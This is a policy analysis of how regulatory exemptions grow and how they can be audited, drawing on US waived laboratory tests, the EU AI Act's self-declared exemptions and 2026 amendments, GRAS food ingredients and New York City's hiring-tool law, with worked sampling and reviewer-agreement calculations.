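CMS inspected a random sample of 200 laboratories in Colorado and Ohio. Some had certificates of waiver, and others had a similar certificate that lets doctors examine samples under a microscope during a patient's visit. Inspectors found significant problems in more than half. The health department's inspector general reported in *CLIA Enrollment and Certification* that about half were ignoring the manufacturer's instructions, did not have them on site, or were running tests they weren't authorized to perform. CMS reported that 10% of the laboratories inspected in Ohio and 7% of those in Colorado were running tests beyond their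 certificates.

CMS then extended the visits to eight more states, and from April 2002 to the whole country. Howerton, Anderson and colleagues, in *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, report the results of 4,214 visits to waived laboratories between 2002 and 2004:

- 12% did not have the current instructions for their tests.
- 21% did not carry out the quality checks in those instructions.
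- 6% used tests or materials past their expiry dates.
- 5% ran tests that were not waived.

These rates are not comparable with the earlier "more than half", although they look much better. The first study counted laboratories with any significant problem, while the later one reports each problem separately. The inspectors also chose the later sites themselves, partly for convenience. CMS's *Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project* explains that CMS announced the visits beforehand, so a laboratory with a week's notice could have printed the current instructions and thrown out its expired strips before the inspectors arrived.

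Staff turnover was part of the problem. At 43% of the sites, the people who ran the tests had changed in the previous year. Most of these sites trained the new staff, but the trainer was often a colleague with no laboratory background. An exemption based on the assumption that anyone can use a product correctly is most likely to fail at sites like these.

Howerton and colleagues concluded that most sites tested correctly, but their visits showed that many sites neglected the one duty the exemption had left in place. The visits cannot show how much harm the exemption caused, because they did not measure how often results were wrong and there was no matching group of routinely inspected laboratories.

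Safety in home use also turned out not to guarantee safety elsewhere. The advisory committee had warned in the early 1990s that a blood sugar meter might carry different risks in a clinic. At home one person uses the equipment, but staff in a care home may use the same equipment on several residents. Howerton and colleagues cite an investigation of hepatitis B spreading among residents having their blood sugar monitored in long-term care homes in three states. A review that considered only the risk of a wrong result could have missed this danger, because the meters may have given the right reading every time.

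The government responded mainly with education. CDC published recommendations, booklets and an online course, and the number of waived sites kept rising. CDC's *Waived Tests*, its current guidance, still warns that these tests "are not completely error-proof" and that some can seriously affect a patient's health if done incorrectly. Blood-clotting tests are one example, because doctors use them to set doses of blood thinners.

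### The EU's exemptions from 2021 to 2026

The AI Act's exemption for listed uses was not in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal. Under that proposal, every system intended for a use on the high-risk list would have been high-risk, even if it performed only a minor task within that use.

In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that listed systems should be high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. Its proposal included the notification procedure described earlier. More than a hundred civil society groups asked for a return to the 2021 approach, arguing that companies would have an incentive to exempt their own products.

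Under the December 2023 compromise, providers could clear their own systems without waiting for an authority to object, but they had to accept the four conditions, the paperwork and the bar on profiling.

None of the high-risk duties had begun, so legislators had no record of how exempt systems behaved and could only predict that certain tasks would be safe. Such predictions are unavoidable in a new law, but the lack of a record is a reason to check them early.

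#### "Safety component"

AI built into a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The 2024 definition covered a component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure would endanger people or property. It left "safety function" undefined.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) limits the term "safety component" to components that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, performance or quality control. But AI counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

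A lift might use one program to predict when office workers will go to lunch and send empty cars to the right floors. If it fails, people wait longer, so it is not a safety component. Another program might close the doors faster at busy times. Its purpose is also efficiency, but it is a safety component because a fault could crush someone's arm.

This narrowing therefore seems modest, and it should spare makers of the first program some pointless work. Its weakness is that the provider decides what would happen if its own component failed. The EU database covers listed uses such as recruitment and visas but not components like these, so if a provider wrongly decides its door program is harmless, there is no entry for anyone to check.

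Under a separate change, if a product needs an outside assessment only because of something like radio interference, that assessment no longer counts toward classifying the AI inside the product as high-risk.

#### Machinery

Legislators also moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of product laws, so the main high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machines, such as a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

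A whole industry has become exempt from the AI Act, but the total amount of AI that has to meet safety requirements under any law may barely change. The Commission must carry over the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It does not have to carry over the deployer's duties, so a factory that uses the saw could have fewer duties than under the AI Act, although workplace safety law still applies.

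The AI Act's duties still apply to products covered by eleven other kinds of law, including those for toys, lifts and medical devices, but the exemption may grow here too. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where one of these laws already gives equal protection, and it can then remove the overlapping duties in the AI Act. Legislators required that the overall level of protection stay the same, so critics can hold the Commission to that standard.

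#### The delay

The grace period for older systems can make the postponement of the high-risk duties permanent for privately used products whose design does not change. The European Union clarified in 2026 that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model.

If private suppliers launched 50 new high-risk products a month, a 16-month delay would let another 800 enter the market under the old rules. Each could stay outside the new rules for as long as its design lasted. Suppliers also have a reason to rush out a first unit in November 2027. This may be the largest of the three expansions, but no authority has to list the products that benefit.

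#### Who asked for what

National governments commented on a draft of these changes in February 2026. Their comments appear in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), some of which can be compared with the final regulation.

| Government | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Ireland | Fixed dates for the delayed duties | Granted |
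| Denmark | Guidance at least six months before the duties begin | Partly granted: guidance on AI in products is due a year ahead, but guidance on monitoring plans only three months ahead |
| Germany, with Ireland's support for considering it | More time to set up national supervision, or a pause before legal action against late countries | The regulation does not move the deadline |
| Ireland | A definition of "financial institution" | Not among the new definitions |
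| Estonia | Keep companies responsible for teaching staff about AI, with government support | Granted in a weaker form |
| Finland | No new bans that might slow the law down | Refused: the regulation bans AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |

Estonia's request concerned a possible exemption for almost everyone. Under the draft, companies would no longer have had a duty to train their staff, and governments would have encouraged them to do so instead. The final version still requires companies to take measures to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

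Finland was right to worry about time, because the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have begun. By then, companies that trusted the old deadline had already paid to meet it, and those that gambled on a delay had saved that money. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off the work of complying.

A request that matches the result did not necessarily influence it. Denmark, for instance, praised fixed dates that were already in the draft. Refused requests at least show that asking was not enough. The requests that shaped the proposal itself may have come earlier than these comments, since Germany sent a position paper in October 2025, about four weeks before the Commission published the proposal.

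### Colorado's first revision

Colorado passed its own AI Act in May 2024, covering systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From the start, it exempted systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", much as the EU's act does. It also exempted ordinary tools such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they played a substantial part in one of those decisions.

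Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. A bill that would have exempted more small companies, among other changes, failed in spring 2025. Legislators tried again in a special session that August, but could not agree on substantive changes and moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

The companies that wanted wider exemptions did not get them in 2025, but every company gained five months. A delay is often the easiest change to agree on, because legislators can support it whether they hope to strengthen the law or weaken it. This five-month delay was less generous than the EU's. The 2024 law gave no lasting protection to systems already in use, so the new date by itself did not create a group of permanently exempt products.

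### Learning or capture?

One explanation for growth is that regulators learn by exempting a few products, seeing that little goes wrong, and exempting more. The rival explanation is capture, in which the companies a regulator oversees come to steer its decisions. If regulators are learning, safety evidence should come before each change, and evidence of harm should sometimes make a category shrink. If they are captured, industry requests should come first, and evidence of harm should make little difference.

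| Decision | Exempt category | Evidence or reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993: CDC stops considering new waived tests | Held | The criteria were too vague |
| 1994: CDC starts again | Grew | "Public concern", with criteria still in draft |
| 1997: Congress waives all home-use tests | Grew | FDA review for use at home |
| Since 2000: the FDA waives other tests one at a time | Grew | Manufacturers' studies of each test |
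| 2026: the EU narrows "safety component" | Grew | The old definition was unclear |
| 2026: the EU delays the high-risk duties | Grew | Standards and authorities were late |
| 2026: CMS ends a pandemic exemption for reading slides | Shrank | The emergency was over |

The history of laboratory tests partly supports the view that exempt categories grow through learning. Unless a test takes the home-use route, its manufacturer must show the FDA before the exemption that the test is simple and that users rarely get it wrong. That evidence bears directly on whether the test should be exempt. The tests themselves also changed. Measuring cholesterol once took trained staff and large machines, and a handheld device can now do it. An exempt category can therefore grow under a fixed standard when products are redesigned to meet it.

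The broader decisions fit less well. CDC resumed waivers before it had settled the criteria, and Congress made home-use tests exempt in every setting two years before CMS began its first surveys of waived sites. Inspectors then found widespread problems, but the category kept growing. Waived testing came up at 29 of the advisory committee's first 49 meetings, according to Anderson, and the committee raised concerns about its quality from 1992 onwards. CDC's *CLIAC Waiver Recommendations* (2014) records that in 2000 the committee's concerns included the lack of required standards for laboratories that use waived tests.

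We would expect that pattern if there were capture, but it does not prove it. Patients benefit from getting test results during the visit, and officials may have judged that this benefit outweighed the harm from careless sites. The committee itself had advised them to consider access to testing.

Another, simpler reason the category did not shrink is its size. The government plans about 8,649 routine inspections a year, according to CMS's *Supporting Statement Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) Application Form* (2026). At that rate, visiting all 255,549 waived laboratories once would take almost 30 years, even if inspectors visited no other laboratories. Howerton and colleagues called visits to every site unfeasible in 2005, when there were fewer than half as many waived laboratories. An exempt category can therefore become too large to bring back under inspection, whatever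 the evidence shows. Regulators can most easily reverse a mistaken exemption in its first few years, but they usually have the least data then.

The EU's 2026 changes show little sign of being based on new evidence about risk. Legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of standards and authorities, a practical reason unrelated to whether the affected systems are safe. The new definition of "safety component" is supported by a reasonable argument about clarity, but not by accident figures for the components it no longer covers. Companies plainly benefit from both changes, though neither requires regulatory capture as an explanation.

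Exempt categories sometimes hold or shrink. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, and EU legislators kept the requirement to register self-declared exemptions. During the pandemic, CMS used enforcement discretion to let specialists examine images of cell samples away from a certified laboratory. MLO's *CMS modifies CLIA post-public health emergency guidelines* (2025) reports that CMS gave these locations six months to obtain their own certificates, and the College of American Pathologists' *CMS issues new CLIA guidance for labs* gives the end date as 23 March 2026. This exemption was easier to end than most because everyone knew it was an emergency measure, and fewer people had built a business on it than on waived tests.

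A fairer test of the two explanations would compare early and late additions to the same category. Later additions should be about as safe as the first ones if regulators were learning, but have more errors if regulators were giving way to pressure. For waived tests, this would mean sending samples with known answers to a few hundred randomly chosen sites, some using tests from the 1992 list and others using recent additions, and comparing the two groups' error rates.

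## Keeping a public record of exemptions

An auditor can only sample exemptions that somebody has recorded. CMS knows where every waived laboratory is because each holds a certificate, so it could send test samples to a few hundred chosen at random. Nobody could do this for the blood pressure wristbands that the FDA no longer reviews, because their exemptions aren't recorded.

An incomplete list also limits what an audit can show. Suppose 800 of 1,000 exempt systems are registered, and an auditor examines all 800 and finds 40 wrongful exemptions, a rate of 5%. The true rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 200 systems all deserve their exemptions, to 24%, if none of them does. More work on the registered systems would not narrow that range. The unregistered systems may well be worse than average, since a provider that did not register may not have read the conditions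 carefully either.

A regulator can estimate how complete its register is by comparing it with a list from another source. It might look up 200 products that appear in public contracts and ought to be registered. If it finds 150, the register covers about 75% of the products it should list that public bodies buy, though the figure for private buyers could be quite different.

### Food ingredients that nobody has to list

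In the United States, a company needs the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use, a status known as GRAS. Since 1958, companies have been able to decide for themselves whether a substance qualifies, and telling the FDA is voluntary. The exemption is self-declared, much like the one in the AI Act, but companies don't have to register it.

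The FDA can count the notices it has received but can only guess how many ingredients companies never reported. The missing records matter most when new evidence appears. If a study linked a plant extract to liver damage and a company had notified the FDA about that extract, staff could look up the company's case for its safety. Otherwise, they would first have to find out which foods contain the extract and who decided that it was safe.

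In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of letting companies judge their own food ingredients safe without notifying the agency, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The rule the FDA proposed in August 2026, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), would still let companies judge their own ingredients but would require them to notify the agency. They could sell an ingredient before filing the notice and while the FDA reviews it, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*. The AI Act is stricter on this point, because a provider must register an exempt system before putting it on the market.

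For ingredients already on sale, companies could file a shorter notice during the first year after the rule takes effect, stating what the substance is and how they use it. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, they would not have to send safety data at first, although the FDA could ask for a full notice later. This seems the right order when a register is started after products are already on sale. A complete list lets officials choose which ingredients to examine first, while requiring full evidence from every company might cause long delays and leave some ingredients off the list.

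The proposal also has exceptions, including one for substances that companies have already successfully notified to the FDA. The FDA loses little information through that exception because it already has the earlier notice. The proposal would also widen an exemption. According to Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule*, the FDA has historically excused packaging materials from approval if people swallow very little of them, and it now wants to extend this to substances added directly to food.

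The FDA is taking comments until 9 December 2026, and the rule may not survive. Some commentators argue that the agency has no legal power to demand these notices, according to *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, expects a significant court challenge. The rule would take effect 60 days after final publication, and companies would have to comply 18 months after that, according to the law firm Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. Even if the FDA issued the final rule on the day comments close, companies would have until August 2028 to comply, 70 years after the exemption began.

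### The dispute over EU registration

The EU nearly dropped its list of exempted systems before any provider had to use it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed ending registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to write an assessment and show it to an authority on request.

The European Commission estimated that the change would benefit at most 1,485 companies, saving them €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster nevertheless welcomed the change as relief for "a vast number of businesses" from a burden the firm considered disproportionate because these systems pose no significant risk. That absence of risk is the provider's own claim, and the register exists partly so that others can check it.

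Those figures appear in a footnote to EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which called the savings "negligible". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported less paperwork in general but wanted to keep registration, for three main reasons:

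- The public can see why a provider considers its system exempt, and a buyer can check this before using it.
- Authorities learn that the system exists before it goes on sale, which may lead them to ask for the written assessment.
- Without registration, providers would have an incentive to, in the words of the accompanying press release from the EDPB and EDPS (2026), "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny".

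The second reason seems the most important, because a right to request a document is of little use to an official who does not know that the product exists. The third is harder to assess, because nobody knows how much providers mind appearing in a database. Providers would gain far more from avoiding the high-risk duties than from avoiding a form, so registration probably deters only some of the doubtful claims.

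If a wrongful exemption costs the people affected €10,000 on average, registration would only have to prevent 15 a year to offset its cost to companies. The EU needs the database for high-risk systems anyway, so adding exempt ones should cost the public little. If each of the estimated 1,485 companies filed one entry, one official spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about six weeks.

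The European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep the registration duty, and Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The two institutions shortened the registration form to make the duty "more proportionate".

### What the shorter form leaves out

The form originally had nine fields, and the amended version in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* has seven. The two missing fields appear in *Annex II*, a copy of the original text from the civil liberties group Statewatch.

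| Field | Now | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Kept | Find out who made the claim |
| Details of anyone filing for the provider | Kept | Contact the person who filled in the form |
| Details of the provider's authorised representative, if it has one | Kept | Reach a provider based outside the EU |
| Trade name and any other unambiguous reference | Kept | Match the entry to a product on sale |
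| Intended purpose | Kept | Compare it with the provider's advertising |
| Condition relied on under Article 6(3) | Kept | See which test to apply, and count the claims under each |
| Short summary of the grounds | Deleted | Judge whether the reasons fit the condition |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Kept | Leave out products no longer in use |
| EU countries where the system is available | Deleted | List the systems on sale in one country |

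The summary of grounds is the greater loss. The school sorter and a program that ranks applicants could both have the purpose "organises school applications" and the condition "narrow procedural task". If the ranking program's supplier had to add two sentences of reasons, it would have to mention the ranking or write something a customer could see was false. An authority can still request the written assessment, which contains the reasons, but the Act gives buyers, journalists and applicants no such right. Legislators accepted the data protection authorities' conclusion but removed much of what the authorities' first argument depended on.

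Deleting this field also saved providers little work. They have to write down their reasons anyway, and summarizing them might take 15 minutes.

Deleting the list of countries was easier to justify, because a provider would have had to update it every time it entered a new market. But without the list, a Portuguese inspector cannot search for exempt recruitment tools sold in Portugal. Searching by provider address would miss a tool that an Irish company sells there. The inspector has to contact the provider of every likely entry, or ask Portuguese employers what they use.

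The form has never included several useful facts: how many people the system affects, which model it runs on, when anyone last checked the claim, and who uses the system. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems on the list, but not their use of exempt ones.

### Police and migration systems

The database's secure section, which holds the visa program, also covers law enforcement systems. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities may access this section, according to the Commission's *Article 49* page.

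These entries are also shorter. They include the provider and the product's name, purpose and status, but not the condition the provider relied on. Article 49 still calls for the list of countries, but that field no longer exists. An inspector with full access would see that the supplier of the visa program had claimed an exemption, but would have to request the written assessment to learn which of the four conditions the supplier relied on.

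The need for secrecy can justify the closed section, but not leaving out the condition under which each system was exempted. A public description of a tool that looks for forged passports might help a forger, but recording "preparatory task" in a file that only officials can read would help no one evade detection. If the condition were recorded, the European Commission could also publish totals, for instance that providers had exempted 40 migration systems, 25 of them as narrow procedural tasks. The public could then see how the category grows without learning about any particular tool.

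### A more useful entry

The FDA has suggested that even three facts about a food ingredient would significantly improve oversight: its identity, its intended use and the basis for considering it safe. JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS* describes a possible minimal register containing these facts. A register of AI exemptions needs a few more, because software can change after its maker registers it and many products can depend on the same model.

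Here is how the school sorter's entry might look, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stable identifier | EX-04183, version 3 (versions 1 and 2 remain available) |
| Intended purpose | Puts each school application into the folder for the grade stated on the form |
| Condition relied on | Narrow procedural task |
| Reasons | The folders are fixed in advance. The program uses only the stated grade and does not score, rank or reject anyone. A clerk opens every folder and can move a misfiled form. |
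| Decided by | The supplier's compliance manager |
| Underlying model | PageReader 2.1, bought from another company |
| People affected | About 400,000 applicants a year, in eight regions |
| Date | First exempted 6 December 2027; this version 14 August 2028, after a change of model |
| Next review | 6 December 2028, or earlier if the model, form or purpose changes |

An official could learn several things from this entry without contacting the supplier. The model changed in August, so the official could reasonably ask whether anyone has checked a few hundred applications since. The sorter also handles close to 500,000 applications a year, the volume above which oversight became worthwhile in the cost test. Two more regional contracts of the usual size would bring it to that level. Because the entry covers all eight regions, the supplier could not make the sorter look small by registering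 each contract separately.

### Confidentiality and cost

Publishing the identifier and the two dates costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets. The federal AI inventories showed that outsiders cannot tell a renamed system from a new one without a permanent identifier. The EU already requires a "Union-wide unique single identification number" when a company tests a listed high-risk system in real-world conditions, so it could issue one for exemptions too. A supplier could still start again under a new product name, so suppliers should have to state on the form whether the product replaces an earlier one.

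The EU's form already includes the system's purpose and the condition for its exemption. Suppliers normally tell customers what a product is for, so they would find it hard to argue that its purpose is confidential, except in policing and similar work.

Companies may object more to publishing their reasons, but a good reason describes what the software does and does not do, which seldom requires explaining how it works. A more realistic worry is that lawyers will copy wording that has worked before. That would make the reasons less informative, although an official could investigate if 50 entries had identical text. Publishing the reasons also lets the supplier's competitors, who are well informed, check them. A company that has paid to meet the high-risk duties has a strong motive to report a rival that claims an exemption by describing the same kind of product as a filing tool.

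The public record needs to give only the job title of the person who decided on the exemption. Publishing an employee's name could invite harassment and would not help most readers, so only the authority needs the name.

The name of the underlying model is the most sensitive field in the register. It can reveal a supplier's business arrangements, and an attacker who knows a weakness in one model could use the register to find every product built on it. But officials need the name to see how many exempt uses would fail together because they share a model. One compromise is to give the authority the model's name and show the public a code. If 60 entries carried the same code, the public could see that they shared a model but not which one. Keeping the field current takes some work, especially if the supplier rents a model that its maker updates often.

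The number of people affected is probably the hardest fact to collect, because the software may run on customers' computers, where the supplier cannot count its uses. An exact figure would also let competitors work out how well the product sells. Reporting the number in broad bands would largely solve both problems. A supplier can usually tell whether its product affects 10,000 people or a million, and would need to update the entry only when the number moved into a different band. The bands should have a boundary at any number that would change the decision, which for the sorter is 500,000.

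If the longer form cost €500 instead of €100, the total for all 1,485 companies would be about €740,000 a year. That is still modest for a whole continent, but each extra field gives providers another reason to decide that Annex III does not cover their product and file nothing. Buyers could reduce this temptation by asking every supplier of recruitment or school software for either a register number or a signed statement that Annex III does not cover the product.

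## Auditing a sample of exempt uses

A register number or a signed statement shows a buyer that a supplier has claimed an exemption, but the claim may be wrong. An authority can estimate how often such claims are wrong by picking some at random and examining them closely. For example, an authority with a register of 1,000 exempt uses and enough staff to examine 120 a year can learn a good deal about the other 880 if it chooses the 120 well.

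### Defining an error and drawing the sample

To identify wrongful exemptions, the auditors should apply the criteria to what each system does today. A program that qualified two years ago but has since gained a scoring feature is now wrongfully exempt. If a file contains too little information to decide, the auditors should ask the provider for more and, failing that, report the case as unresolved. Counting the exemption as correct would reward providers for writing as little as possible. The auditors should list separately any use that meets the criteria but still looks dangerous, because the remedy is to change the criteria.

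To sample from the register, the auditors save a dated copy, merge duplicate entries so that no system has two chances of selection, number the remaining entries and use a computer to select from them at random. Nobody should then replace a difficult case with a more convenient one, as inspectors could when they chose which waived laboratories to visit.

### How many files to check

The rule of thumb for the school sorter's error rate also works here. If n random files contain no wrongful exemptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 60 clean files, the bound is still 5%, or nearly 50 wrongful exemptions on a register of 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean files by this rule, or about 260 if the auditors allow for the register having only 1,000 entries.

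That allowance matters more for short lists, such as the 110 US federal uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Suppose 11 of those determinations are wrong. The chance that the first file drawn is sound is 99/110. If it is, 98 of the remaining 109 are sound, so the chance for the next file is 98/109, and so on. The chance that 26 files in a row are all sound is:

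99/110 × 98/109 × … × 74/85 ≈ 0.044

This is a hypergeometric probability, which can be written more briefly as C(99, 26) / C(110, 26), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b files from a set of a files. The chance of missing all 11 errors is 4.4%, so the chance of finding at least one is 95.6%. With 25 files, the chance of missing them all is 5.004%, so 26 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%.

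| Wrong determinations among the 110 | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 22 | 13 |
| 11 | 26 |
| 5 | 49 |
| 2 | 86 |
| 1 | 105 |

Anyone who suspects that only one or two of the 110 determinations are bad might as well read them all. At two hours each, that would take one person less than six weeks.

A sample large enough to detect errors may still be too small to estimate accurately how many there are. If three of the 26 files were wrong, the best estimate would be 13 wrong determinations among the 110, but the 95% interval would run from 4 to 30. These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every wrongful exemption they read. If they recognised only 80%, they would need to read a little over 30 files to have the same chance of catching at least one of the 11.

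### Checking more of the riskier uses

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 registered uses affect jobs, benefits or asylum claims, and that 15 of those 100 were wrongly exempted. A random sample of 120 would include only about 12 of the 100, with a one in eight chance that all 12 were correctly exempted. If the authority instead draws 60 files from this high-stakes group and 60 from the other 900, it will probably catch several of the mistakes that could hurt people most. Its sample will no longer resemble the register, however, so it will have to correct for that later.

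The authority should define the high-stakes group before it draws the sample, using facts such as the system's purpose and the number of people affected. If it sorted the files after reading them, it could move an awkward case into whichever group made the results look better.

### Reviewing without seeing the original decision

Two reviewers now independently classify each of the 120 files. A clerk first removes the provider's conclusion and arguments, leaving the description of what the system does, because people who have just read a good argument for an exemption may be inclined to accept it. Reviewers could still guess the original decision, because every file came from a list of exempt uses. The authority should therefore mix in some files on systems under full oversight. These extra files also show how often providers accept duties they could have avoided.

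Suppose the reviewers reach these conclusions about the 120 exempt uses:

| | Reviewer B: qualifies | Reviewer B: does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: qualifies** | 102 | 4 |
| **Reviewer A: does not qualify** | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 110 files, or 92%. But reviewer A approved 88% of the files and reviewer B approved 90%, so they would often have agreed even if they had approved files at random. The chance of both approving a file would have been about 79.5% and the chance of both rejecting it about 1.2%, which makes 80.7% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers improved on luck:

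kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.917 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A low kappa suggests that the criteria are unclear, so a provider that reached a different answer may have been reasonable. But kappa also falls when nearly all files have the same answer. If half the files had qualified and the reviewers had still agreed on 92% of all files, kappa would have been 0.83. The authority should therefore publish the whole table with the kappa.

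A third reviewer can settle the ten disputed files. Until then, the number of wrongful exemptions could be between 8 and 18. If the third reviewer rejects the exemption in two of those files, the total will be 10.

### Testing the live system

A file may describe a program as it was a year ago, or as the supplier wants it to be, so the auditors also need to test the systems whose files passed review.

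For the school sorter, a tester would first check that the version in use matches the register. The tester would then submit pairs of invented applications that state the same grade but differ in other ways, such as the family's address or the child's marks. Both applications in a pair should go to the same folder. The tester would also check all the program's output, including fields that clerks don't normally see, for a score or a change in the order of the files. The invented applications need clear labels so that none of them is given a school place.

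Watching a clerk use the program for an hour may reveal more than the tests do. If staff open applications in the order the program lists them and stop when the places run out, the order affects who gets in. Both the tests and the observation are best done at a school that uses the product, because a supplier could prepare a special version for a demonstration at its own office.

Suppose these tests reveal two more wrongful exemptions, for a total of 12.

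### Estimating the rate and acting on it

Of the 12 wrongful exemptions, nine are among the 60 high-stakes files and three are among the 60 others. Dividing 12 by 120 gives an error rate of 10%, but this is too high, because high-stakes uses make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the register. Weighting each group by its size gives:

(100 × 9/60 + 900 × 3/60) / 1,000 = (15 + 45) / 1,000 = 6%

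Each ordinary file represents 15 uses and each high-stakes file fewer than two, so one more error among the ordinary files would have raised the estimate to 7.5%. An authority should check more ordinary files if it mainly wants an accurate overall rate, and more high-stakes files if it mainly wants to prevent harm.

The authority then deals with the 12 cases and searches the register for similar ones, such as claims from the same provider or with identical wording. Before the audit, it should set the error rate that would trigger a check of a whole group. At a threshold of 10%, the high-stakes group's 15% error rate would mean reading the remaining 40 files. If the reviewers disagreed mostly about one condition, the authority should rewrite its guidance on that condition before blaming providers for misreading it.

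### Finding uses that nobody registered

Auditors have to look for unregistered products in records kept for other purposes, such as procurement records. Private employers sometimes ask for experience with a named product in job advertisements, which shows that they use it. Complaints can lead auditors to products that appear in neither source.

Auditors can also use two independent lists to estimate how many products are on neither. Suppose they find 200 school admissions products in procurement records and 150 in job advertisements, with 60 on both lists. The procurement records contain 60 of the 150 advertised products, or 40%. If they also contain 40% of all products, there are about 200 / 0.4 = 500 in total. The auditors have found 290 different products, so about 210 are on neither list.

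The estimate depends on the lists being independent. Popular products are more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the two lists cover different kinds of school, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

By comparing lists, the New York state comptroller's auditors found algorithmic tools at New York City's education department that the city's published reports on its agencies' tools had left out. At a council hearing, a city technology official said that agencies are responsible for identifying and reporting their own tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024). The comptroller checked again and found that the city still had no complete inventory as of April 2026; Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)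 reported the finding. The city had promised an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June, but by September it had budgeted for six posts and announced little else.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's rules for private employers show how hard an audit is without a register. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

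The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means that the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't apply if an employer gives equal weight to a computer score, an interview and past experience, and never lets the score overrule the other two. Raising the score's weight to 34% and lowering the others to 33% each would bring the tool under the law.

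Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and they don't have to tell anyone when they decide it doesn't. Two companies can use the same product and reach opposite conclusions, and an applicant to either one has no way to check.

#### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added companies that ranked among the top internship providers or had appeared in an earlier pilot study. After removing those with no presence near New York, they randomly sampled 391 of the remaining 511.

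Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched for employers' bias audits and notices to candidates. They had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page. In the first round, two students searched separately for each employer's documents. The researchers told the students to save anything that looked relevant, then removed the false positives themselves. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as possible bias audits were bias audits.

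| | Employers | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without current openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The study cannot show whether the hundreds of others were breaking the law. An employer that appeared to have nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have kept an unfavourable audit private, notify candidates by email, or have posted everything where a job seeker would not find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could not determine how many employers were required to comply.

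Consumer Reports then emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. The 26 replies revealed two bias audits that the students had missed. Twenty-three of the employers replied that the law did not apply to them. An auditor would want to examine these claims, but the researchers had no power to demand evidence. One employer explained that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is a valid reason for the law not to apply.

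Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups' selection rates in the published audits fell below the four-fifths standard in US employment rules. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry estimated that many tools, perhaps most, fall below it. Clients of several audit firms paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. A company might reasonably fear that a bad ratio would help someone sue it, so the published ratios probably come from the fairer tools. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

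The students' results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants, because companies that recruit from Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. Because the students did not submit applications, they also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

#### What the state auditors found

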